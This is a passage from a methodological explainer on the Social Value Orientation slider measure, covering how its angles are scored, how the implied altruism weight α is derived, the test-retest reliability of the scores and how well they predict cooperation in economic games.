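| 7 | 100/50 to 70/100 | 81/81 | 70/100 | 78/88 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 90/100 to 100/90 | 95/95 | any | 95/95 | 0 | none |
| 9 | 100/70 to 50/100 | 81/81 | 100/70 | 81/81 | 0 | 3 |
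| 10 | 100/70 to 90/100 | 93/93 | 90/100 | 93/93 | 0 | 2 |
| 11 | 70/100 to 100/70 | 85/85 | any | 85/85 | 0 | none |
| 12 | 50/100 to 100/90 | 94/91 | 100/90 | 100/90 | 1 | 0 |
| 13 | 50/100 to 100/50 | 75/75 | any | 81/69 | 1 | none |
| 14 | 100/90 to 70/100 | 93/93 | 100/90 | 100/90 | 2 | 0 |
| 15 | 90/100 to 100/50 | 91/94 | 90/100 | 91/94 | 0 | 1 |

The index is the average distance from equality divided by the sum of the two average distances:

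index = distance from equality / (distance from equality + distance from joint gain)

The index is 0 for someone who always picks the most equal option and 1 for someone who always picks the option with the largest total, or joint gain. In items 8, 11 and 13, every option has the same total, so these items can't measure a preference for joint gain. Across the other six, Ruth's choices are 4 steps from equality and 8 from joint gain. These distances average 4/6 and 8/6 of a step per item, so her index is 4/(4 + 8) = 0.33, closer to equality than to joint gain.

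The published formula doesn't specify how to treat the three constant-total items. If Ruth's distance from joint gain on them counts as zero and her distance from equality counts as usual, the index becomes 5/(5 + 8), or 0.38. A researcher should state which version they used. The nine-option form also makes the index coarse. Only 12 steps separate perfect equality from perfect joint gain on the six informative items, so each step changes the index by about 0.08.

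The index makes sense only for people whose choices are prosocial. A perfect individualist takes 100 in every secondary item, which puts them 24 steps from equality and 24 from joint gain on the six informative items. Their index would be 0.5, the same as for a person who gives equal weight to equality and joint gain.

Item 13 is the same line as item 5 with its ends swapped. If someone completes all 15 items, comparing these two answers checks their consistency without extra questions. Ruth chose 81/69 both times.

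### Nine options, five options or a slider

On the paper form, respondents mark a point on the line and then write down the two payoffs. Writing the payoffs is redundant, but a mismatch between the mark and the numbers shows that the respondent hasn't understood the task. In the online version, respondents move a slider and the two payoffs update as it moves.

Murphy told Crosetto, Weisel and Winter that people very rarely mark a point between the nine printed options, as they report in *A flexible z-Tree and oTree implementation of the Social Value Orientation Slider* (2019). Limiting answers to those nine options therefore loses little information, and it also suits respondents that answer in text, such as language models.

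Jann and Werthmüller (2024), in *Social Value Orientation among Swiss Adolescents in the Context of the Transition*, cut the nine options to five. Most people in their national survey answered on a phone, where nine columns are awkward, and the researchers expected technical problems with sliders. They argued that only the ends and the middle matter in most items. The answers of 2,618 people, aged 17 on average, did cluster at those points, which suggests that most understood the task.

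The format changes the reference angle for a perfect inequality minimiser, because no printed option in item 4 gives both people exactly the same payoff. The closest is 63/68 with nine options and 68/58 with five, while a continuous slider can stop at about 64.6/64.6. The minimiser would therefore score 37.5° with nine options, 34.9° with five and 36.6° on a slider. The other ideal types either choose only the ends of a line or can choose any point along it, so their angles stay the same.

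With a real slider, the researcher must also decide where the handle starts. The oTree version by Crosetto and colleagues can start it at the middle of the range or at a random position. A person who leaves every slider in the middle scores 22.6° and counts as prosocial, though the researcher can identify them by their vector length of 32.5. Random starting positions keep people who don't move the sliders from all getting the same angle, but make them harder to identify.

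The original online version shows the items in random order, while the paper form has a fixed order. Random order spreads any effect of earlier items on later ones across the sample. Researchers should store the endpoints with each answer, because item numbers can differ between versions. For instance, the form in a March 2011 draft by Murphy and colleagues swaps items 1 and 5.

### Real or hypothetical money

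Murphy and colleagues drew four people per session by lottery and carried out one of each person's decisions at 50 Swiss cents a point, and winners received 81.70 francs on average. Jann and Werthmüller paid every twentieth respondent and a random other person according to one decision. In *Test–retest reliability of the SVO-Slider Measure and other psychometric measures of personality*, Frei, Wehrli and colleagues (2025) used much smaller stakes with online workers, paying 50 cents per 100 points for one randomly selected decision. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues used hypothetical payoffs, on the grounds that most SVO studies do.

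Paying for one random decision is better than paying for all of them, although the oTree version allows both. If every decision counts, a person who wants equal total payoffs can take 100/50 in one item and make up for it in another, so neither answer shows how they value that item's options on their own. A person whose utility is linear in both payoffs would answer the same way under either rule.

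With real payments, someone also has to receive the money. Crosetto and colleagues offer two arrangements:

- **Ring matching:** A gives to B, B gives to C, and so on until the last person gives to A. Everyone gives and receives, but with different people.
- **Random dictator matching:** People are in pairs, and after both have answered, the computer picks one whose choice counts.

In ring matching, A might give more to B because A expects to receive something from another participant. Random dictator matching reduces this problem, but each person's choices then have only a 50% chance of counting. Crosetto and colleagues note that this may lead people to answer more strategically or follow norms more closely.

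### Software

Murphy and colleagues provide paper forms, a spreadsheet for quick scoring and a script that also checks transitivity. Crosetto and colleagues provide one program for z-Tree, which many economics laboratories use, and one for oTree, which runs in a web browser. Both can present the six primary items or all 15, in English, French, German or Italian. The z-Tree program has discrete options and a slider, while the oTree program has only the slider. The oTree program dates from oTree 2.1.9 and may need updating.

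Both programs can scale the payoffs up or down. At half scale, the centre of the circle moves to 25/25, so calculating the angle by hand requires subtracting 25 instead of 50. Displaying two decimals helps with small amounts, because rounding to whole numbers would distort the trade-offs.

Three details of the output can cause mistakes. The programs store the index from the secondary items as an "inequality aversion score", but a higher score means less concern with equality. They record −99 for people whose choices fit neither prosocial motive, so analysts have to remove these values before calculating an average. The programs also report an α for each person, which is the tangent of the SVO angle. A perfect altruist gets an α of 1.83, even though no finite α describes someone who puts no weight on their own payoff.

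## What weight a slider angle implies

Ruth's slider angle was 33.2°, which has a tangent of 0.655. If the formula tan θ = α applied to her score, she would value a stranger's money about two thirds as much as her own. The programs by Crosetto and colleagues make this conversion, so their example respondent, with an angle of 22.8°, gets an α of 0.42. Xia and Li's *Concept of Social Value Orientation in Measuring Cooperative Behavior Incentive in Games* converts in the other direction, from an α of 0.5 to an SVO angle of about 27°.

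The formula correctly gives the direction of a person's preferences, but not the angle that the slider measure produces. A linear chooser with an α of 0.5 scores 37.1° on the slider, compared with 27° from the formula. One with an α of 0.42 scores 28.6°, compared with 22.8°.

### Where each answer flips

Every slider item is a straight line, so each step along it changes the two payoffs by the same amounts as the step before. If the first step raises a linear chooser's utility, every later step raises it equally, and the chooser goes to the end. A middle point is as good as the ends only when every point on the line is equally good. A linear chooser therefore treats each item as a choice between its two endpoints and switches between them at a single value of α, the switching weight.

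For item 6, the choice between 100/50 and 85/85, the switching weight is the chooser's loss divided by the other person's gain, which is 15/35, or 3/7. The same calculation works for the other five items.

| Item | End that is better for the other | Opposite end | Cost to chooser | Gain to other | Switching weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85/85 | 85/15 | 0 | 70 | 0 |
| 2 | 100/50 | 85/15 | −15 | 35 | −3/7 ≈ −0.43 |
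| 3 | 50/100 | 85/85 | 35 | 15 | 7/3 ≈ 2.33 |
| 4 | 50/100 | 85/15 | 35 | 85 | 7/17 ≈ 0.41 |
| 5 | 50/100 | 100/50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 6 | 85/85 | 100/50 | 15 | 35 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 |

The cost in item 2 is negative because the chooser also earns more at the end that is better for the other person.

*An accurate and efficient measure of welfare tradeoff ratios* (Qi, Vul and Powell, 2025) gives the same six weights. "Welfare tradeoff ratio" is another name for α.

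### The seven possible scores

Six switching weights divide the possible values of α into seven ranges, and everyone within a range gives the same six answers. An α of 0.2 is above the switching weights of items 1 and 2 and below the other four, so someone with this α chooses 85/85, 100/50, 85/85, 85/15, 100/50 and 100/50. An individualist who picks 85/85 in item 1 gives the same answers, so both score 7.82°.

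| α | SVO angle | Tangent of the angle | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| below −0.43 | −16.26° | −0.29 | competitive |
| −0.43 to 0 | −7.82° | −0.14 | individualistic |
| 0 to 0.41 | 7.82° | 0.14 | individualistic |
| 0.41 to 0.43 | 28.6° | 0.55 | prosocial |
| 0.43 to 1 | 37.09° | 0.76 | prosocial |
| 1 to 2.33 | 52.91° | 1.32 | prosocial |
| above 2.33 | 61.39° | 1.83 | altruistic |

In three of the seven rows, the tangent is outside the range of α that produces the score. In the other four, it matches only one value in that range. The angle also changes unevenly as α rises. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.41 leaves the angle unchanged, but raising it from 0.41 to 0.43 adds 29°.

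For a linear chooser, α is not highly sensitive to individual differences, nor is it a ratio-level score, where twice the score represents twice as much of the thing measured. Murphy and colleagues claim both properties for their response format. Qi and colleagues describe the measure better, as having high resolution but low sensitivity. It can produce many different angles, but people with quite different weights can get the same one.

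A perfect individualist can score 7.82°, the most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample, but so does someone who would pay 40 cents to give a stranger a dollar. Ackermann and colleagues treat 0° as the mark of perfect selfishness, but a linear chooser gets that score only if their α is exactly zero and they choose 85/50 in item 1, where they are indifferent between the options.

Many people probably have an α between 0 and 0.41. *The Many Faces of Human Sociality* (Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk, 2016) estimated the weights of 160 students in Zurich from choices between two payoff pairs. About half belonged to a group that would pay, on average, 15 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead and 7 cents when behind. People with these weights would all score 7.82° if they answered the slider without error.

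The slider also couldn't distinguish between the results of two versions of the analysis by Stanley and colleagues. People appeared to value their own payoffs about three times as much as a stranger's in the version with 476 candidate utility functions, and roughly nine times as much in the version with 526. Leaving aside the envy and guilt terms in those functions, these ratios correspond to α values of 0.33 and 0.11, which give the same slider score.

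### The categories as ranges of α

Murphy and colleagues' category boundaries fall between the seven scores, so each category corresponds to a range of α. An error-free linear chooser is competitive if α is below −0.43, individualistic from there to 0.41, prosocial up to 2.33 and altruistic above that. The individualistic category therefore includes both people who would pay 40 cents to take a dollar from a stranger and people who would pay 40 cents to give a stranger a dollar.

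Taking the tangent of the boundary angles gives limits of −0.21, 0.41 and 1.55. The middle one is correct to two decimals only by coincidence, and the other two are far off.

These ranges are almost the same as those from Ackermann and colleagues' single four-option question, where the answer changes at −0.43, 0.43 and 2.33. A researcher who uses only the categories therefore learns hardly more about a linear chooser from six slider items than from that one question. The categories are still used, for example in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026), a study of language models that repeats the formula and cut-offs unchanged.

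### Two agents with the same score in a donation game

Suppose two players each decide whether to pay 1 so that the other receives 4. Giving has the same effect on both payoffs whatever the other player does. A linear chooser who weights the other's payoff by α therefore gives if 4α is greater than 1, which means α is greater than 0.25.

An agent with an α of 0.1 keeps its money, and an agent with an α of 0.4 gives. Both score 7.82° on the slider, which the tangent formula converts to an α of 0.14, implying that neither will give. The second agent applied the same α in both tasks, but a researcher who compared its score with its move might conclude that its stated preferences don't match its behaviour.

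The same thing happens whenever the benefit is more than about 2.4 times the cost, because the threshold then lies between 0 and 0.41. In the public goods game that Bilancini and colleagues used, a linear chooser contributes if α is above one third, so the slider couldn't separate contributors from non-contributors with a positive α either.

Smaller benefits cause a similar problem at a higher score. If giving costs 1 and yields 1.5, an agent gives only when its α is above 0.67. Agents with an α of 0.5 and 0.9 both score 37.09°, but only the second gives. The slider separates givers from non-givers well only when the benefit is about 2.4 times the cost or equal to it, because those are the only ratios at which the threshold for giving matches a jump in the score.

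### What answers between the ends mean

Real respondents often stop partway along a line, as Ruth did in items 4, 5 and 6. A linear chooser would do this only if α were exactly 0.41 in item 4, 1 in item 5 and 0.43 in item 6, so no single α explains her answers.

One possible explanation is error. People may not notice small differences in value, or may not care enough to move the slider to the very end. To see how this affects the angle, suppose the chance of stopping at a point is proportional to exp(λ × utility), where λ is the person's sensitivity to differences in utility. A point worth 10 units more is about 20 times as likely to be chosen at λ = 0.3, but only 2.7 times as likely at λ = 0.1. The table shows the angles calculated from the average payoffs that such people would choose on a continuous slider.

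| α | No errors | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.8° | 7.2° | 12.2° |
| 0.25 | 7.8° | 13.3° | 17.0° |
| 0.40 | 7.8° | 21.6° | 22.1° |

Errors make the slider more informative in one way, because people with different weights no longer get the same angle. This is an advantage in human samples, which always contain some error. But the angle then depends on how many errors a person makes as well as on α. Someone with an α of 0.10 who makes many errors scores about 12°, close to the 13° of someone with an α of 0.25 who makes fewer.

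The vector length would only partly reveal the difference. It is about 40 in the middle column, the average de Matos Fernandes and colleagues found, and about 36 in the last column, still above their cut-off of 35.

Curved utility can also lead people to stop partway. If each extra unit of money matters less than the one before, giving up the first few units hurts less than giving up later ones. For someone who maximises √own + 0.8 × √other, the best choice in item 5 is about 91/59. At 100/50 they would pay up to 1.13 to give the other person one more unit, but at 91/59 they would pay only 1, which is what it costs. The most they would pay changes with the payoffs, so it no longer equals the 0.8 in the formula.

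A third explanation is a preference for equality. Qi and colleagues found that many slider scores clustered at 36.61°, the score of someone who always picks the most equal point on a continuous slider. They suggest that scores between 7.82° and 36.61° could come from people who maximise their own payoff on some items and choose equality on others.

People who weigh the other's payoff more when ahead than when behind can produce the same pattern. Bruhin and colleagues estimate that about 40% of their sample would pay 86 cents to give the other person a dollar when ahead but only 19 cents when behind. In item 4, where a linear chooser switches ends at an α of 0.41, someone with these weights moves from 85/15 towards the other person's end but stops where the payoffs are equal. Their score is 28.6°, the same as that of a linear chooser with an α of 0.42, even though their weights are 0.86 when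 ahead and 0.19 when behind.

The individual answers give some evidence about which explanation applies. Someone who only wants equality stops partway in items 4 and 5 but goes to an end in the other four, so Ruth's answer to item 6 doesn't fit that pattern. In item 2, both payoffs rise together, so nobody who values both has a reason to stop in the middle, and a middle answer is a fairly good sign of error.

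Group averages are even harder to convert into weights. If half of a sample scores 7.82° and the other half 37.09°, the average is about 22.5°. Its tangent is 0.41, but the sample may include nobody with an α close to that.

### Choosing questions that separate the weights

Some researchers may already have the data they need. The slider's nine secondary items don't count towards the angle, but they have switching weights too. These come from the endpoints that Murphy and colleagues list:

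| Secondary item | Switching weight |
|---|---|
| 15 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 0.6 |
| 8, 11 and 13 | 1 |
| 9 | 1.67 |
| 14 | 3 |
| 12 | 5 |

Items 15 and 10 divide the long range from 0 to 0.41 into three parts. In item 15, the agent with an α of 0.1 picks 100/50, while the agent with an α of 0.4 gives up 10 and picks 90/100. But people who like equality will stop where the payoffs are equal and reveal little about their α.

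A new study would do better to use two-option questions whose switching weights are spread over the range of interest. Qi and colleagues calculate that if α may be anywhere from −2 to 3, a fixed list needs 9 questions to locate it within an interval of 0.5, and 49 for an interval of 0.1. Choosing each question based on the last answer, so that it halves the remaining range, reduces these numbers to 4 and 6, but one early mistaken answer sends the search into the wrong half.

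Bruhin and colleagues' experiment is a good model for a fixed list. It used 39 choices in three sets of 13. In one set the chooser was ahead in both options, in another the chooser was behind in both, and in the third the chooser was ahead in one option and behind in the other. This allowed separate estimates of the weights for being ahead and being behind. The cost of helping varied within each set, and the weights at which a chooser would switch options were closest together around zero, where a small difference separates people who help from people who harm.

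Another remedy is to bend the line. On a suitable curve, each point is the best choice for a different α, so one answer can identify the weight. Qi and colleagues built such an instrument, the Lambda Slider, which takes its name from their symbol for the altruism weight. In their first experiment, position x on the slider paid

own = 70 − 11.25x²

other = 50 + 22.5x

The best position for a linear chooser is x = α. An agent with an α of 0.1 picks about 69.9 for itself and 52.3 for the other person, while one with an α of 0.4 picks 68.2 for itself and 59 for the other person.

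Qi and colleagues tested whether people look at the payoffs or treat such a slider as a kindness scale and choose "fairly nice" regardless. They shifted the range of x while keeping the physical slider the same, and people moved the handle roughly as a constant α predicts. This is strong evidence that people look at the payoffs, though the analysis included only 16 people.

The main weakness of the curve is that an agent loses little utility by choosing the wrong point. If the agent with an α of 0.1 picks the point for 0.4, it loses only about one unit. This makes a single answer noisy, and Qi and colleagues estimate that the average of three would be about as reliable as a six-item slider score. Their participants also clustered at the point where both payoffs were equal, so the curve doesn't remove that problem.

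### Estimating α from two-option choices

With error-free answers, α lies between the highest switching weight at which someone gives and the lowest at which they don't. Real answers usually contradict each other somewhere, so the estimate needs a model of error. The usual one is the logit, in which the probability of choosing the generous option is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(Δown + αΔother)))

Δown is the chooser's payoff from the generous option minus their payoff from the alternative, and Δother is the same difference for the other person. λ is again the sensitivity to differences in utility. At the switching weight, the expression in brackets is zero, so the probability of giving is 50%. A larger λ makes the change from giving to not giving sharper.

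Suppose a participant, Sam, answers 24 questions. The generous option always gives the other person 40 more and Sam between 2 and 22 less. Each reduction appears in four questions, with different starting amounts. In one question, Sam can take 100 and leave the other person 20, or take 90 and leave 60, which gives a switching weight of 10/40, or 0.25. Neither option is an equal split, and Sam is ahead in both, so the result is his weight when ahead.

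| Cost to Sam | Switching weight | Times Sam gave, out of 4 | Probability from the fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 4 | 99.9% |
| 6 | 0.15 | 4 | 98.5% |
| 10 | 0.25 | 3 | 80% |
| 14 | 0.35 | 1 | 20% |
| 18 | 0.45 | 0 | 1.5% |
| 22 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.1% |

Any statistics program can fit the model as a logistic regression with Δown and Δother as predictors and no intercept. The coefficient on Δown is λ and the coefficient on Δother is λα, so dividing the second by the first gives α. For Sam, the coefficients are 0.69 and 0.21, and α is 0.30. His answer is easy to check because his choices are symmetrical around 0.30.

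The program gives standard errors for the two coefficients, not for their ratio. If b₁ is the coefficient on Δown and b₂ the coefficient on Δother, an approximate formula for the ratio is

variance of α = (var(b₂) + α² var(b₁) − 2α cov(b₁, b₂)) / b₁²

The standard error of Sam's weight is 0.03, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.24 to 0.36. He would probably give when the donation game's threshold is 0.25, but the interval includes values slightly below 0.25, at which he wouldn't. The tangent of a slider angle has no interval to show this uncertainty.

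About 91% of the information about Sam's α comes from the eight questions with switching weights of 0.25 and 0.35. The other 16 were too easy for him to reveal much. If all 24 questions had used those two weights, the standard error would have been about 0.018. A researcher can't know in advance which weights will be most informative, but can start with a wide range and then ask a second set of questions with weights near the first estimate. Exact repeats are less useful than they look, because someone who remembers an earlier answer may repeat it, and the calculation would count that as new evidence.

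The logit also fails at both extremes of consistency. If Sam had always given at a cost of 10 or less and never at 14 or more, the best-fitting λ would be infinite. The program would then show a warning or a very large standard error, and the right conclusion would be that α is between 0.25 and 0.35. If his answers were unrelated to the payoffs, λ would be close to zero and almost any α would fit. Bruhin and colleagues excluded 14 of 174 people for this reason, because they had switched back and forth several times as the cost of helping rose.

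## How stable the scores are in people and what they predict

Sam's 24 answers gave an α of 0.30 with a standard error of 0.03, but that error covers only one sitting, and he might score quite differently a month later. To measure how much scores change, researchers give the same people the same instrument twice and correlate the two sets of scores. This correlation is called the test-retest reliability. A correlation of 1 means that people keep the same positions relative to each other, and a correlation of 0 means that the first score doesn't help predict the second. Shifts that everyone shares don't affect the correlation, so it would still be 1 if every angle fell by 5°.

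A low correlation between test and retest scores can come from careless answers or from real changes in how people feel about strangers. Real change over a week is probably small, so retesting after a short interval mostly measures error.

### The 2011 comparison

Murphy and colleagues recruited 56 people for three weekly sessions. Participants took the triple dominance and ring measures in the first session, the slider and triple dominance measures in the second, and the ring and slider measures in the third. Slider angles correlated at 0.915 between the second and third sessions (46 people), and ring angles correlated at 0.599 between the first and third (44 people). The samples are small, so the 95% intervals are wide (roughly 0.85 to 0.95 for the slider and 0.37 to 0.76 for the ring), but they don't overlap.

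The slider had two advantages over the ring in this design. Its two tests were one week apart, while the ring's were two weeks apart. Participants also took the ring in their first session, but had practised on two similar instruments before they took the slider. Practice probably matters, since the triple dominance measure left far fewer people unclassified the second time.

The consistency figures, 98% for the slider and 55% for the ring, are also hard to compare because the ring has four times as many questions, which gives people more chances to answer inconsistently. Most of the inconsistencies must have been minor, because the ring could classify everyone in the first session and all but 2% in the third.

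The two instruments seem to measure much the same thing. Correlations between ring and slider angles ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, depending on the sessions, and averaged about 0.65. Dividing this average by √(0.599 × 0.915), the standard correction for unreliable scores, gives about 0.87.

### Longer intervals and larger samples

Later studies mostly found lower correlations for the slider. The table includes *Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives*, a study of students by Bakker and Dijkstra, and *Social Values Orientation Measure Scale*, a study of Argentine students by Reyna, Belaus and colleagues (2018).

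| Study | Time between tests | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 1 week | 46 | 0.92 |
| Frei and colleagues | 1 week | 820 | 0.79 |
| Reyna and colleagues, unpaid | about 1 week | 155 | 0.75 |
| Reyna and colleagues, paid | about 1 week | 62 | 0.35 |
| de Matos Fernandes and colleagues | 1 month | 299 to 343 | 0.75 to 0.84 |
| Bakker and Dijkstra | 3 months | 86 to 89 | 0.60 or 0.70 |
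| de Matos Fernandes and colleagues | 5 months | at most 308 | 0.66 |
| Frei and colleagues | 2 years | 451 | 0.64 |
| Frei and colleagues | 4 years | 397 | 0.58 |

Two figures appear for Bakker and Dijkstra because later papers report their result differently. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues, who include both of them, give 0.60 for 86 students, while Frei and colleagues give 0.698 for 89. The two papers may have excluded different people. With either figure, the slider still had the highest reliability of the three instruments, and this time all three were measured over the same interval.

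The Dutch panel of de Matos Fernandes and colleagues is the most informative for ordinary use. They gave the slider to 495 people from a representative national panel every month from January to June 2021. Among the 230 people who took part in all six waves, the intraclass correlation was 0.78, which means that about 78% of the variation in scores came from differences between people and the rest from month-to-month changes in each person's score.

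These numbers give a rough margin of error for one person's angle. The standard deviation of the scores was 13.0°, so the typical error is 13.0 × √(1 − 0.78), or about 6°. For Ruth, who scored 33°, a 95% range would run from about 21° to 45°. If she retook the test, her score would have to move by about 17° before we could be reasonably confident that she had changed.

Most people's scores change very little between waves, though a few change a lot. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues report an average change of 3.36°, but they appear to have counted the first wave, which has no earlier score, as a change of zero. Without it, the average is about 4.0°, and about 45% of the changes are smaller than 1°. A single different answer can produce a large change. If someone who scores 7.8° switches from 85/15 to 50/100 in item 4 and changes nothing else, their score rises to 28.6°.

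First attempts seem to be the least reliable. In the Dutch panel, the correlation between scores in neighbouring months rose from 0.75 at the start to 0.84 at the end. The researchers excluded 80 of 495 people (16%) for inconsistent answers in the first wave, but 37 of 345 (11%) in the last. Some of this improvement may have come from less careful people dropping out, but a practice item would be an easy precaution.

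### Four years of scores

Frei and colleagues followed 1,009 American online workers from 2015 to 2019. In the sixth wave, 397 remained, and those who left had similar SVO scores to those who stayed. The study's correlations compare people's ranks, so they show whether someone near the top of the sample stayed near the top.

If we treat the one-week figure of 0.79 as the test's reliability, we can divide the four-year figure of 0.58 by it to estimate the stability of the underlying preference, which comes to about 0.73. Much of the apparent change over four years would then be measurement error that was already present after a week.

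The average angle also fell by about 0.6° a year. Frei and colleagues can't tell whether people became more selfish because they had grown used to the task or because of something in the wider world. The drop is too small to matter for one person, but a study that measures a group before and after a treatment needs a control group to separate the treatment's effect from this decline.

Some items were much more stable than others. Over two years, answers correlated at 0.57 for item 4, which runs from the altruistic to the competitive point, but at only 0.38 for the item between the altruistic and prosocial points and 0.26 for the one between the individualistic and competitive points. Frei and colleagues conclude that people are consistent about whether to consider someone else's benefit, but less consistent about how far to go. Another possible explanation is that almost everyone gives the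 same answer to the unstable items. On the individualistic-competitive item, people in the Dutch panel left the other person an average of 48 to 49 points out of a possible 50. When nearly everyone chooses the same end of the range, a few slips are enough to produce a low correlation.

Slider scores, which correlated at 0.64 over two years, are stable by the standards of economic games but not by those of personality tests. Frei and colleagues also gave the same people other tests. The correlation over the same period was 0.45 for a single dictator game and 0.33 for a single prisoner's dilemma. It was 0.70 for a 14-item questionnaire about helping others. A very short personality questionnaire, with only two questions per trait, had correlations of 0.76 to 0.87 over a year and a half.

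### Does real money make scores less stable?

The odd result in the table is the 0.35 that Reyna and colleagues found when they paid participants according to their choices. The sample was small, with a 95% interval of about 0.11 to 0.55, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap from their unpaid result of 0.75.

Payment can't be the whole explanation either. Murphy and colleagues paid by lottery and found the highest correlation, while Frei and colleagues paid much smaller amounts and found a correlation of 0.79. Something else about the Argentine paid sessions may have made people's answers less consistent, or the effect of payment may depend on how it is done. De Matos Fernandes and colleagues leave the question open. The 2011 study alone is not enough reason to assume a reliability of 0.9 when participants are paid.

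### What the scores predict

Murphy and colleagues also tested whether the score predicts behaviour. They had 100 new people complete the slider and then play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with an anonymous partner, again with a lottery for real money. The correlation between angle and cooperation was 0.239, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.42.

Suppose that half of the players cooperate and scores are roughly normally distributed. With a correlation of 0.239, about 60% of people in the upper half of the scores would cooperate, compared with 40% in the lower half. Guessing each person's move from their score would therefore be right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Cooperators would score about 6° higher than defectors on average, which is no more than the typical error in one person's angle.

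A correlation of this size is strong enough for comparing groups or explaining some of the variation in an experiment, but too weak for deciding whether to trust a particular person. A study needs about 135 people to have an 80% chance of finding a significant correlation of this size.

Three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found similar or slightly higher figures. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) found an average correlation of 0.30. *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018) found 0.32 across 39 studies and 5,521 people. The largest, *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020), covers 51 personality traits and six kinds of game. Of all the traits, SVO correlated most strongly with prosocial behaviour,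 with an average of 0.26 across 248 samples and 42,779 people.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Balliet worked on all three papers and Pletzer and colleagues took many of their studies from the earlier analysis. The pooled figures also combine results from different instruments. In Pletzer and colleagues' analysis of expectations, 16 of the 33 studies used the triple dominance measure and only six used the slider.

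The average conceals a lot of variation too. Thielmann and colleagues give a 95% prediction interval, the range in which the true correlation in a new study would probably fall, and it runs from zero to 0.53. Part of the variation depends on the game:

| Decision | Correlation with SVO | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Returning money to someone who trusted you with it | 0.40 | 6 |
| Giving in a dictator game | 0.32 | 37 |
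| Cooperating in a social dilemma | 0.28 | 182 |
| Trusting someone with money | 0.27 | 15 |
| Making an offer that the other person can reject | 0.24 | 24 |
| Responding to such an offer | −0.03 | 25 |

Thielmann and colleagues expected this pattern. They argue that concern for others shows most clearly when people have a chance to exploit someone, and a person who can only accept or reject an offer has no such chance. In social dilemmas, SVO likewise predicted cooperation better when the conflict between personal and joint gain was greater.

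The top two decisions most resemble the slider, since the chooser divides money and the other person can't respond. Item 5 of the slider is a dictator game with a restricted range. Thielmann and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity probably helps explain why SVO ranks first among the traits. The figure for social dilemmas is therefore a better indication of whether a score predicts behavior in a different kind of task.

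Across three studies, Reyna and colleagues found that the scores' predictions were only partly consistent and varied with the game and with whether people played on paper or on a computer.

### Payment in the game

Payment might also affect how well the scores predict cooperation. Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 in studies that didn't pay participants and 0.23 in studies that did. This may be because cooperating with imaginary money costs nothing, so both the test and the game become ways for people to describe themselves.

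Thielmann and colleagues later compared 53 samples that played for hypothetical outcomes with 169 that played for real ones. After controlling for the type of game, the group size and whether the game was repeated, they found no sign that incentives changed the correlation with SVO. This evidence is stronger because it draws on more studies and controls for more differences. A researcher planning a paid experiment would still be wise to calculate the sample size from a correlation of 0.23. That figure is close to what Murphy and colleagues found with real money, and if the true correlation is higher, the experiment will have only a few more participants than necessary.

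### The role of expectations

People with higher SVO scores also expect others to cooperate more. Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of 0.21 between SVO and expecting cooperation, and of 0.63 between expecting cooperation and cooperating, which is about twice the correlation between SVO and cooperation. They then split the total link between SVO and cooperation, 0.317, into 0.121 that ran through expectations and 0.196 that didn't. So a little over a third of the link might be due to high scorers expecting more cooperation from their partners.

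Pletzer and colleagues found that both prosocial and selfish people cooperate more when they expect their partner to cooperate. In the ten studies that allowed a comparison, the correlation between expectations and cooperation was 0.68 for prosocials and 0.58 for individualists and competitors combined. This contradicts an older theory that expectations matter only to people who already want to cooperate, and that selfish people should take advantage of a partner they expect to cooperate. As in Bilancini and colleagues' public goods game, a fixed weight on the other's payoff doesn't seem to fully explain these correlations.

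The split assumes that expectations cause cooperation, but people may also decide what to do first and then expect others to do the same. Pletzer and colleagues point to an earlier meta-analysis of 104 studies, in which expectations and cooperation were equally correlated whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. That counts against the idea that people only invent their expectations afterwards to justify themselves, but someone who already intends to cooperate could still project this intention onto the partner before choosing. Experiments that change people's expectations are better evidence, and Pletzer and colleagues cite some in which raising trust also raised cooperation.

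### A single choice is a noisy criterion

SVO scores may correlate weakly with choices in the game partly because the choices themselves are unstable. If people don't make the same choice when they play again, no test can predict that choice well. Frei and colleagues found that prisoner's dilemma choices correlated at only 0.33 over two years, which supports this explanation.

The usual correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.79 for the slider and 0.33 for the game, Murphy and colleagues' correlation of 0.239 becomes 0.47. This probably overcorrects, because some people really change over two years. Thielmann and colleagues cite studies with retest correlations of 0.70 to 0.80 for behaviour in games. Using 0.75 for the game gives a corrected correlation of 0.31.

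The reply is therefore right in principle, but how much it helps depends on a reliability that nobody has established precisely. The corrected figure estimates how closely a person's general orientation is related to their general tendency to cooperate, so the correlation for predicting a single move is still about 0.24.

A better remedy is to measure cooperation more than once. If each participant played five one-shot dilemmas, each with a different stranger, the correlation between the slider and their average cooperation should rise from 0.24 to somewhere between 0.27 and 0.35, depending on which reliability estimate is right. The results need to stay hidden until the end so that earlier partners' behavior doesn't affect later moves.

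More rounds won't help, though, with linear choosers who get the same slider angle despite having different weights.

### What to report

Readers can judge an SVO result only if they know how the researcher got it. The following details matter most:

- **The angle.** Give the mean, the standard deviation and preferably a histogram of the continuous angles, because people near a boundary often change type on a retest. Scores tend to cluster near 8° and 35°, so the mean may describe hardly anyone.
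- **The consistency checks.** Name the check and the cut-off, say whether the cut-off was fixed in advance, and give the number of people who failed each check.
- **The exclusions.** Give the main result with and without the excluded people. In the Dutch panel, raising the minimum vector length from 35 to 40 lifted the intraclass correlation from 0.78 to 0.90, but it cut the number of people with six usable waves from 230 to 103. A high reliability may therefore describe only the most consistent half of a sample.
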